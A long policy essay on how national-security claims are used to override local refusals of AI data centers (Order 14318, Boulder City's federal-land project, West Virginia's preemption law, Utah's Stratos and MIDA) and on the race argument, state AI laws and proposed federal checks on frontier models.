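A data center usually needs zoning approval from a city or county, and often state permits for water and air pollution. Many towns have refused approval, and some have banned data centers. Supporters often answer that national security depends on these buildings. In a few places, officials have overcome local opposition by offering federal land, passing a state law against local limits, or putting the site under a special state authority. Elsewhere, the refusals have often stood.

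### The claim of military necessity

President Trump made the national security claim for the whole industry in Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order includes AI data centers in his plans to extend America's lead in technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership".

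Utah officials made a more specific claim for Stratos, a huge data center planned for northern Utah. According to the Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, the undersecretary of the Air Force asked a state agency to find sites for computing centers with their own power supply, because defense operations depend on computing and power. East Idaho News' *Commissioners OK controversial data center proposal for Box Elder County* quotes Paul Morris, the agency's director, as saying that an Air Force official called the request "a national security imperative".

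This claim is plausible, because the armed forces use AI and a data center with its own power plant could keep running if the public grid failed. But it does not explain why the data center has to be in a particular valley. Morris said the Utah site was especially suitable because it was near a gas pipeline, fiber-optic lines and educated workers, which any commercial data center would also want. He also said some of the users would directly benefit national defense, but he would not give details, so the public cannot tell how much of the computing the military would use.

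Trump's claim is broader still and, like the "Defense" label on the interstate highways, says nothing about the military value of any one site.

### What Order 14318 does

The order tells federal agencies to help "qualifying projects", which include data centers, power lines, gas turbines and chip factories. A project can qualify in any of four ways:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
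- it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for electricity
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so every such project meets the second test without anyone having to show that it serves national security.

Qualifying projects can receive federal loans, grants and tax incentives. The order also aims to shorten federal environmental reviews. Agencies must look for types of construction they can exempt from a full NEPA study, and must presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. Wildlife officials are to review common construction work for ten years at a time, instead of project by project.

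These changes could make it harder for opponents to delay a data center in federal court, since many of their lawsuits depend on finding a flaw in a federal review. But the order does not mention zoning. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, concluded in April 2026 that the order does not override state permits, local zoning or the regulation of electric utilities. States that run their own air-quality programs have kept their timetables. The order also does little to shorten the long wait to connect a large data center to the power grid.

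Trump suggested going further in January 2025, when he announced Stargate, a private plan to build AI data centers, and said he would help "through emergency declarations". He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, but that did not exempt the Constitution Pipeline from needing a New York water permit. Order 14318, issued six months later, declares no emergency and does not invoke the Defense Production Act, the law his administration used to restart the Santa Ynez pipeline. It cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law, and directs agencies to act within existing statutes. Under *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, Trump would need a statute to set aside a town's zoning.

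### Federal land

The government can avoid local zoning more easily on land it owns. Executive Order 14318 directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer land for data centers and lets the Defense Department lease out parts of military bases. The Energy Department had already asked companies in April 2025 for their views on building AI data centers on its land, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

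The Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. At Oak Ridge and Savannah River, no private owner is left to refuse a data center, and the counties lost most of their control over the land decades ago. A wartime land seizure can therefore remove local vetoes over projects nobody imagined at the time.

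Bazilian and Owens (2026) point out in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* that a developer with a federal site must still arrange a lease, an environmental review, electricity, financing and construction.

#### The Townsite project

Boulder City, a small city near Las Vegas, became the first test of putting a data center on federal land outside the old weapons sites. Townsite Solar 2, a Texas-based company, had an option to lease 88.5 acres from the city for solar panels and batteries. Late in 2025 it asked to build a 170-megawatt data center there instead, according to w.media's *Townsite Solar 2 shifts Boulder City data center to federal land* (2026). In May 2026 the city's planning commission voted unanimously not to recommend the plan.

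The company also had federal permission to build a solar plant on a nearby federal parcel managed by the Bureau of Land Management. Solis (2026), in *Boulder City Council seeks to stop data center on BLM land*, reports that the company had asked the bureau in 2025 to let it build a data center there. It was therefore pursuing both sites before the planning commission voted. The bureau agreed on June 26, and the company withdrew its application to the city.

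The federal parcel lies within the city's limits, but the city had no vote on its use. "We didn't have a chance to say yes," Mayor Joe Hardy said, as quoted by The Nevada Independent. City officials said that the bureau had not consulted them and that they learned of the approval only afterward.

The bureau also avoided a new environmental study. It decided that a data center was "similar in type and intensity of land use" to the solar plant it had assessed in 2023, KTNV reported. It reasoned that both projects were industrial and mainly electrical and would use the same land and power line route. It acknowledged that the data center would be a greater fire risk than solar panels but noted that the surrounding desert had little vegetation to burn. Mike Ford, a former senior official at the bureau, called this reading of the rules "unprecedented in my personal experience" in Boulder City Review's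 *Loophole lets data center evade public's scrutiny*.

The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cites Order 14318 and describes the project as support for innovation and economic growth. It does not claim that the armed forces need the project. The bureau had power over the project because it owned the land, and the order made data centers a priority use of that land.

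Boulder City's council voted unanimously in July to appeal. The city's attorney, Brittany Walker, argued that federal law required the bureau to consult the city in earnest before approving a use it had never allowed. Nevada congresswoman Dina Titus (2026) wrote to the bureau to demand public consultation on data centers on public land. KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reported on December 2 that the project faced legal and environmental scrutiny after an appeals board ruled in the dispute.

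Walker maintained that the city could still regulate the site in some ways. She has some legal support, because a private company on federal land has less protection from state and local rules than the government itself. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit for a private mine in a national forest. But it distinguished rules that limit environmental damage from land-use rules, and it assumed that federal law displaced land-use rules in the forest. Boulder City might therefore be able to limit noise or pollution from the data center but not forbid it.

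### West Virginia's ban on local limits

A state can remove a local veto much more directly than the federal government can, because counties and cities get their powers from the state and the legislature can usually take them back. West Virginia did this for data centers in 2025 with House Bill 2014, one of Governor Patrick Morrisey's priorities. Walker reported for West Virginia Public Broadcasting that the House of Delegates passed the bill 88 to 12. According to The Intelligencer's *Site certification rules released for West Virginia's new data center microgrid law* (2025), the law took effect that July.

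The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* covers large data centers and "microgrids", small private power networks that can supply them, once the state's commerce secretary has certified the project. Counties and municipalities cannot limit the construction or operation of a certified project "in any way". Certified projects are exempt from local zoning, building permits and inspections, and from local rules on noise, lighting and views. They also don't need a town's consent, even where another state law would require it.

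Under the bill, companies must still pay local sales taxes and service fees and follow the state building code. But The Observer, a local newspaper, noted that the state would collect the additional property taxes from new data centers instead of the county or city. Residents could lose both control over a project and much of the revenue that might have persuaded them to accept it.

The legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. In the section that removes local powers, it also gave reasons unrelated to security: creating jobs, raising revenue and having uniform rules across the state. It did not require the commerce secretary to find that a project serves national defense.

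West Virginia had the legal power to pass this law without the security claim, and could have passed the same law for shopping malls. The claim may have won some votes, but the large majority suggests that the bill did not need much help. The state's legislators chose to override their own towns without being forced to by the federal government. Other states have done so in milder forms, by setting deadlines for permits or limiting the reasons a town can refuse one.

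### Stratos and Utah's military development authority

In Utah, the security claim gave Stratos, a proposed data center project, access to an existing state agency with unusual powers. The investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary is promoting the project through his company O'Leary Digital. It would cover up to 40,000 acres (about 62 square miles) in Box Elder County, north of the Great Salt Lake, though the governor's office says most of that area would stay undeveloped or open to grazing.

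Officials and the developer have described the project's power plant as 7.5 to 9 gigawatts (7,500 to 9,000 megawatts). In December 2026, KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* gave the figure as 7.5 megawatts. That must be a misprint, because a project that small would have met the power limit in the ban the article describes. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* had reported the larger figure in October, along with a limit of 1.5 gigawatts for the first phase.

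| Project or rule | Power in megawatts |
|---|---|
| Data centers that Box Elder County still allows | Less than 10 |
| AI data centers covered by Order 14318 | More than 100 |
| Townsite | 170 |
| Stratos, first phase | Up to 1,500 |
| Stratos, complete | 7,500 to 9,000 |

Cost estimates differ even more. An O'Leary spokesman put the whole project at $1 billion in May, while *A Private Data Center Got Labeled a Military Project*, published by the small news site The BL:UF, puts it at $100 billion. The lower figure is hard to believe for a complex of this size.

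#### MIDA's powers

The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) dates from 2007. Knox and Cabrera (2026) explain in *5 things to know about MIDA* that Hill Air Force Base had recently survived a national round of base closures, and state leaders wanted to protect such bases by developing the land around them. MIDA's later projects include a 381-room hotel near a ski resort that offers 100 rooms at special rates to active and retired service members.

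The governor appoints five of the seven members of MIDA's board, and the leaders of the two houses of the legislature appoint one each. Three of the governor's choices must be elected officials from towns or counties near MIDA's projects, but voters do not elect anyone to the board. The officials who appoint its members can dismiss them at any time.

The Utah Legislature's *Authority Creation and Powers* exempts land in a MIDA project area from county and city ordinances, including those on land use, health and business licenses. If another law requires a local government's consent to something in the area, MIDA gives that consent instead. It can also issue bonds, impose certain taxes and keep up to three-quarters of the new property tax revenue for 25 years.

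The county has a veto at the start. Under the *Utah Code*, MIDA can include private land outside a city in a project area only if the landowner agrees and the county's governing body passes a resolution of consent. That consent is then "irrevocable". MIDA may rely on it to sign contracts and borrow money, which would be difficult if each new county commission could reverse the decision. Opponents have 30 days to challenge a project area after its plan takes effect.

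The law barely defines what makes a project military. A project area must include some military land, but the private land need not adjoin it. Before approving a plan, the board must find that it serves a public purpose, makes economic sense and promotes the community's welfare, but not that the armed forces need the project. The Cole Act of 1941 was stricter in this respect because it required a presidential finding.

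#### The votes of April and May 2026

The state's economic development office referred Stratos to MIDA in January 2026, after deciding that a data center of this size had a military use. Morris told county commissioners that MIDA often rejects proposals because they lack a military component. Stratos therefore might not have reached MIDA without the security claim.

MIDA's board approved the project area on April 24. On May 4 the three Box Elder County commissioners met at the county fairgrounds, where hundreds of people had come to protest. Many feared for the Great Salt Lake, which is already short of water. When the audience shouted them down, the commissioners moved to a side room, showed the rest of the meeting on a screen, and unanimously passed both resolutions the project needed. Their chairman, Tyler Vincent, cited jobs, economic development and national security. The public had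 sent the county more than 2,500 comments, 262 of them from county residents.

Commissioner Lee Perry later said that the county could do little to block Stratos because it had not zoned the land. If he was right, a landowner might have built a data center there without MIDA. But the county could still have refused the resolutions and started zoning the land. By consenting, it gave up the power to apply new zoning to the site. By contrast, when MIDA had earlier wanted to put its hotel on open land in the ski town of Park City, the city acted to preserve the land. MIDA took the project to neighboring Wasatch County, which had approached it about working together.

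#### The referendum

Opponents formed a group called Box Elder Accountability Referendum and asked for a public vote on the resolutions. In late May the county attorney, Stephen Hadfield, rejected three applications. Utah voters can reverse only legislative acts, which make new law (Cabrera, 2026, *Box Elder County residents won't get to vote on data center referendum*). Hadfield classified the resolutions as administrative acts because they carried out the existing MIDA law and approved a specific contract.

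The sponsors replied that nothing had obliged the commissioners to consent. They argued that the decision was legislative because the commissioners had weighed competing public interests and transferred control of a vast area. They cited a 2018 ruling in which, by their account, the Utah Supreme Court let voters decide on major development plans. The sponsors' description of what the commissioners did on May 4 seems fair, but Hadfield could also point to a state law that had set out the choice for the commissioners in advance.

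The group sued to get its vote, and in August the county and O'Leary asked the judge to dismiss the case (Winslow, 2026, *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*). *A fight over one word* (Banta, 2026) describes the second issue in the case, whether the county's consent is irrevocable. Even if a judge decides that the resolutions were legislative, voters might be unable to undo a consent that state law has made permanent. The sponsors can answer that a law binding the county to its consent should not apply until voters have had a chance to reject that consent.

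In June, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents sued the officials who had approved the Stratos project (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*). That case and two other lawsuits over Stratos were still pending in October.

#### Elections and the December ban

Voters could still remove the officials. Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost the Republican primary in June, and KSL reported that Stratos contributed to their defeat. In November, *After data center controversy* (Marchant, 2026) reported that the commission would have two new members. Stuart Adams, the state Senate president and a MIDA board member, also lost his Senate seat. The BL:UF attributes his loss to Stratos, though there may have been other reasons.

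In May, Governor Spencer Cox praised Stratos as "forward-thinking investment", but by August he too had become more critical. *Box Elder data center process was 'not good,' Gov. Cox says* (Baird, 2026) reports that he wanted to reform MIDA and give his own office a bigger role in such projects. He already appointed five of MIDA's seven board members.

On December 2 the commissioners unanimously banned data centers in the parts of the county outside its cities, except those that need less than 10 megawatts of power and use less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. They also zoned the county's unzoned land, so that future developers would have to go through the planning commission. Voters angered by Stratos had brought about these changes, but neither measure applies to Stratos itself. The temporary moratorium that the county adopted in June did not apply to it either.

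State agencies can still refuse Stratos the permits it needs for air pollution, wastewater and water rights. Water rights may be the hardest to obtain. The governor's office had compared the project's ongoing water demand to that of a large office complex. In October O'Leary Digital's chief executive, Paul Palandjian, estimated it at just under 900,000 gallons a day, which is about 1,000 acre-feet a year, or 100 times the county's new limit. The state says this is less than farms and ranches on the land now use. Environmental groups have challenged the application for the water.

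Stratos is only partly a case of displacement. The county commission had a veto and chose not to use it, but residents lost the power to reverse that choice by replacing the commissioners or, unless the courts rule otherwise, by referendum. In Okinawa, by contrast, the national government overrode governors who were still refusing.

### Where refusals held

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from West Virginia. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a temporary moratorium on new data centers in 2026, citing their use of electricity and water. Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop construction until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, but said she would have signed it if it had made an exception for a data center that already had approval.

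The Trump administration has not tried to preempt these measures directly. In a December 2025 order, Trump proposed a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not their data center laws. The order also threatens to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, pointed out that this part makes no exception for data center laws. An administration could try to use that threat against a moratorium.

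A local ballot measure can block a data center only on land that the voters control. Boulder City's charter requires voter approval for new uses of a 107,400-acre area that the city owns, and the city put a question about data centers there on its November ballot. The vote could not affect the proposed Townsite data center, which is outside that area, according to Boulder City Review's *Proposed data center draws ire of some Boulder City residents*.

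The Regulatory Review reports that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of data center projects in 2025, but does not explain how this total was calculated. The total counts a project that starts six months late in full, just as it counts a canceled one, so it should not be read as the value of what opponents stopped. Developers also announce prices for projects they may never finance, and those prices can differ widely, as the estimates for Stratos show. A company that loses one site may build on another, as the Army did with Sentinel. The figure is good evidence that local refusals are common and expensive, but it does not show how much, if at all, they have reduced the country's total computing power.

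### British ministers and local refusals

British ministers have a power over local planning that no American president has. If an English council refuses permission for a building, the developer can appeal to the national government. An independent inspector usually decides the appeal, but ministers can take it over and decide it themselves.

In September 2024 the British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The designation entitled them to more government support during emergencies such as cyberattacks but did not exempt them from planning law. The following year ministers used their ordinary appeal power to approve two data centers that councils had refused on protected land around London, one at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire and one at Iver in Buckinghamshire. The ministers' main reason was the economic need for data centers.

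Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the Iver approval in court because the government had not required an environmental impact assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made an error and that the court should quash the permission. Buckinghamshire's refusal had not stopped the data center, but opponents found a flaw in how ministers had overruled the refusal, much as Memphis residents did when they sued over Overton Park.

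## The race argument and the checks on AI models

A county can block a company from building a data center, but that gives it no control over the AI models the company trains elsewhere. Most American rules on the models themselves come from state legislatures. Since 2025, the Trump administration, some members of Congress and several AI companies have tried to displace those rules, often by warning that regulation would help China. Congress has not agreed to displace them. By December 2026 it was considering new federal checks on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

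### The case for racing

The race argument is that a rival, usually China, will gain a decisive lead in AI if the United States slows or restricts its own development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

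The serious argument behind these slogans is that the first country to have advanced models may gain a military advantage, because the models can find weaknesses in computer systems and might help people design weapons. The United States cannot make China follow American safety rules, so if only Americans slow down, a less careful government may build the dangerous technology anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point to Congress in 2023. He expected grave threats from AI within two or three years but argued that an American pause would only hand the power of AI to adversaries.

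The race argument is strongest against state laws. Companies usually release the same model nationwide, so a California rule can affect users in Texas. California's legislators pass the rule, but every state is harmed if it slows American developers. In 2025 OpenAI told federal officials that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Federal lawyers had reasoned the same way about the National Guard when they argued that a governor should not be able to thwart national policy.

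The companies would also save money if the rules disappeared, so legislators have a reason to check their claim, though it could still be true. But the claim is too broad to check easily. A legislator can know that the country is in a race without knowing how many weeks a particular reporting rule would delay the companies.

### Replies to the argument

Abiri, a law professor, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" because governments give up safety rules to gain speed. The trade can improve national security only if an early lead lasts, if the rules slow developers significantly, and if leading adds more security than hasty development takes away. Abiri doubts all three.

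American leads have not lasted long. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion for China. Abiri points to falling costs, published models and researchers who change jobs as reasons. American limits on chip exports also pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently.

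These measurements end in early 2025, and some exaggerate the convergence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But two models that both score near the maximum will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work.

Supporters of racing can reply that if China is only months behind, a rule that delays American developers by a few months could erase their lead. Abiri would answer that such a brief lead is worth little, but its value depends on what a country could do with it. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, a small lead could grow, but if rivals can copy each advance, it will soon disappear. Abiri concedes that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive strategic benefits.

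Much of the research Abiri cites on whether rules slow developers concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is weak evidence about AI, where how much a rule slows developers depends heavily on what it requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, which they can do while they continue to train models. A license that took a year to obtain would delay them much more.

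Abiri's strongest point is that a hastily built American model can endanger Americans. Without rules, companies could spread tools for cyberattacks and, later, for making biological weapons. Developers racing toward AI that surpasses humans might also deploy systems they cannot control. A rival that steals or copies the winning model would also gain from the rush.

China also regulates its developers. In 2023 its government dropped a plan to require licenses for all generative AI services but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Abiri describes this as a narrower version of the same sacrifice. The Chinese rules serve political control at least as much as safety, so they do not show that China would accept a mutual slowdown.

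According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July 2026 statement called Pacing the Frontier. The statement asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Pacing the Frontier did not ask the United States to slow down alone, so it accepted part of the race argument but rejected the conclusion that the only response is to go faster.

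### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed it. Senators tried linking it to broadband money and then shortening it to five years, but neither change won enough support. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

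Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They considered attaching it to the annual defense authorization act, the same kind of bill Congress used in 1986 to limit governors' control of the National Guard. They gave up in December because they lacked the votes.

#### The December 2025 order

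President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11 he signed an executive order that described the country as in a race with adversaries. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose their share of the money left over from a $42.5 billion broadband program, and agencies had to consider putting similar conditions on other grants. Trump also proposed a federal law to override state AI laws, but it would spare those on child safety, data centers, and state governments' own use of AI.

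An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law is invalid for some other reason. Trump suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork came from other states. An AI model that a company offers to Californians is arguably similar. A warning about China adds little, because the argument concerns trade among the states.

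States kept passing AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law within days, and Illinois has since enacted one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws in these states and California cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In November 2026, California was still working out how to implement SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

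SB 53 is weaker than most of the local vetoes over infrastructure. Companies do not need California's approval to release a model, so the state cannot block a release the way New York blocked the Constitution Pipeline when it denied the project a water permit. Preempting SB 53 would mainly remove a duty to disclose information.

#### The drafts of 2026

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws on model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes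 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Later proposals generally offered stronger federal oversight:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal check it would create |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Mainly existing federal programs, written into law |
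| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on three specific subjects | Transparency reports, independent audits and an emergency power |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, late 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | A power to block dangerous models |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the September draft. The trend was uneven. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety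 bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Congress could preempt state AI laws without a security claim. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* described its subject as frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". A supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said its uniform standards were better than a patchwork of fifty state laws. Congress gave gas pipeline companies the power of eminent domain in 1947 for much the same reason.

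### The federal checks

#### Voluntary testing and audits

Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to a small group of trusted partners. In June 2026 Trump then signed an order on government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. In August the White House reviewed a testing framework with four companies. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the framework lets companies submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. Companies do not have to take part, and the government has classified the framework's threshold.

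On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

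The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could therefore meet its December deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

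#### The bills before Congress

Three bills would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would test the models and what a company would need before releasing one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check the models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
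- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but a company would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet federal standards. It would hold developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

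The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, announced it on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups had asked the Senate for mandatory federal minimum standards that states could add to. Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue even though Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

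### Which methods would work on AI models

#### Withdrawn consent

Congress could legally preempt state AI laws about as easily as it withdrew part of the governors' veto over National Guard training. It would not have to prove that the laws help China, just as it did not have to prove that the Honduras mission mattered. The obstacle is political. Most of the state attorneys general who took sides in *Perpich*, the National Guard case, supported the federal government, but forty attorneys general opposed the AI moratorium. Its sponsors also offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

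#### Money

Federal money persuaded states to build highways they might otherwise have refused. Trump's threat over broadband money is weaker because Congress set the terms for highway aid before the states accepted it, whereas Trump added a condition to a program Congress had already created. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol, but said that such conditions must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the grant. States can argue that Congress never made broadband aid depend on a state's AI laws. The threat might still discourage an undecided rural state that needs the money from passing an AI law.

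Opponents stopped the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository by persuading Congress to end its funding, one of their best methods. Congress cannot stop a frontier model this way, because private investors pay for it.

#### Emergency orders

The Energy Department used the Defense Production Act to order the Santa Ynez pipeline restarted, and a president could try to give an AI company a similar order. If the Ninth Circuit accepts Judge Wilson's reading of the act, that order could displace any state law that kept the company from obeying it. SB 53 would probably survive, because a company can publish a safety framework and still do the work the government ordered. A state ban on training large models would conflict with the order directly, so the pipeline case matters most for strict AI laws that states have not yet passed.

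The government could also use the act to override a company's own refusal. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to do this after Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. It labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead.

#### Seizure

The government could in principle condemn an AI model as it condemned the farms at Hanford, because the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as well as land, but it would need a statute. It could copy the model and leave the company with the original. However, it could not condemn the engineers who know how to improve the model, so taking a frontier developer would be less useful than taking farmland.

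The effect on the states might be larger than on the company. If the federal government owned and ran the most advanced models, its immunity from state regulation would largely exempt them from state AI laws, even if Congress never preempted those laws.

#### Secrecy

AI models would be easier to keep secret than weapons plants were. Hanford's farmers could at least see the name DuPont on the workers' badges. A county inspector can measure a data center's noise and water use, but those measurements don't show what the models inside can do, so outsiders depend on what the company tells them. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into these models.

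A security claim could reduce disclosure further without changing any state law. SB 53 lets developers remove information from their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. Because the federal testing threshold is secret, people outside the government and the companies may be unable to tell whether a model should have been tested. The Navy's opponents at West Loch lost because the fact they needed to prove was classified, and someone trying to enforce an AI safety rule could face the same problem.

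### What is different about a model

A developer that one county turns away can train the same model in another state, and the model's users will not notice the difference. This weakens local refusals. Relocation also settled several earlier disputes in a way that would not work for AI. Nixon could satisfy Boston's suburbs by moving the missiles to North Dakota, but moving a training run does not make the model safer, because a model that can attack a power grid can do so from anywhere. A compromise over a dangerous model would have to change how the developer tests it, who can use it or how quickly its abilities grow.

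The people an AI model might harm are also spread across the country, so no senator has a special duty to them. Opponents of the MX shelters lived mainly in two states, whose senators had strong reasons to help them. People at risk from AI may therefore find it harder to organize than ranchers defending their own land, but they are also harder to isolate than Okinawans, whom the rest of Japan can easily outvote. Every member of Congress has constituents who use AI or worry about it, which may help explain why only one senator voted to keep the moratorium.

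Delay is also a less reliable check on AI models than on infrastructure. A lawsuit that stops a pipeline leaves the land unchanged while the judges decide, but once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, no court can recall all the copies. A check on the most dangerous models has to work before a company releases them or begins using them internally. State rules that mainly require reports cannot do this unless someone else has the power to act on them.

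### Security claims that create checks

So far, American officials have cited security both to remove checks on AI models and to add them. Those who make the race argument see China as the threat, while those who argue for testing and licensing see the model itself as the threat.

Atomic energy is the usual precedent for such controls. After the Second World War, the War Department supported a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running the atomic program. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and in 1946 Congress chose a civilian commission instead. People could support civilian control, and later the licensing of private reactors, while accepting that the country was competing with the Soviet Union.

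Presidents of both parties have since used security to justify checks on AI. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training of their most powerful models and share safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the policy archive AGORA lists it as defunct. Less than a year and a half later, his administration was arranging to test models before release. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September also cited national security as a reason for binding standards.

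*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) helps explain why the same word can lead to such different policies. The study measured which terms appeared near each other in American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025. European texts linked AI safety to legal categories and product certification, Chinese texts linked it to social stability and content control, and American texts emphasized managing risks in areas such as jobs, education and finance. Guo and Zhang conclude that each government turns a general fear of AI into the kind of rule its institutions already make. Word patterns cannot prove that institutions caused the difference, and the American documents included Biden's revoked order. But the Accord, with its private auditors and voluntary deadlines, fits their description of the United States.

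The nuclear precedent has limits. In 1946 the government already owned the plants and the nuclear material, which inspectors could count and guard. Private companies own today's frontier models, and a thief can copy a model without removing anything. The advanced chips used to train models are more like uranium, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

Checks that begin as security measures also tend to give power to the federal executive. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the Accord's deadlines. The three bills would give the main role to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest.

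A federal check can also displace a stricter state one. Minnesota lost its limits on radioactive releases this way in 1971. The bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force, but their sponsors may have to give up that protection to win votes or the president's signature. The Senate's September draft already combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.
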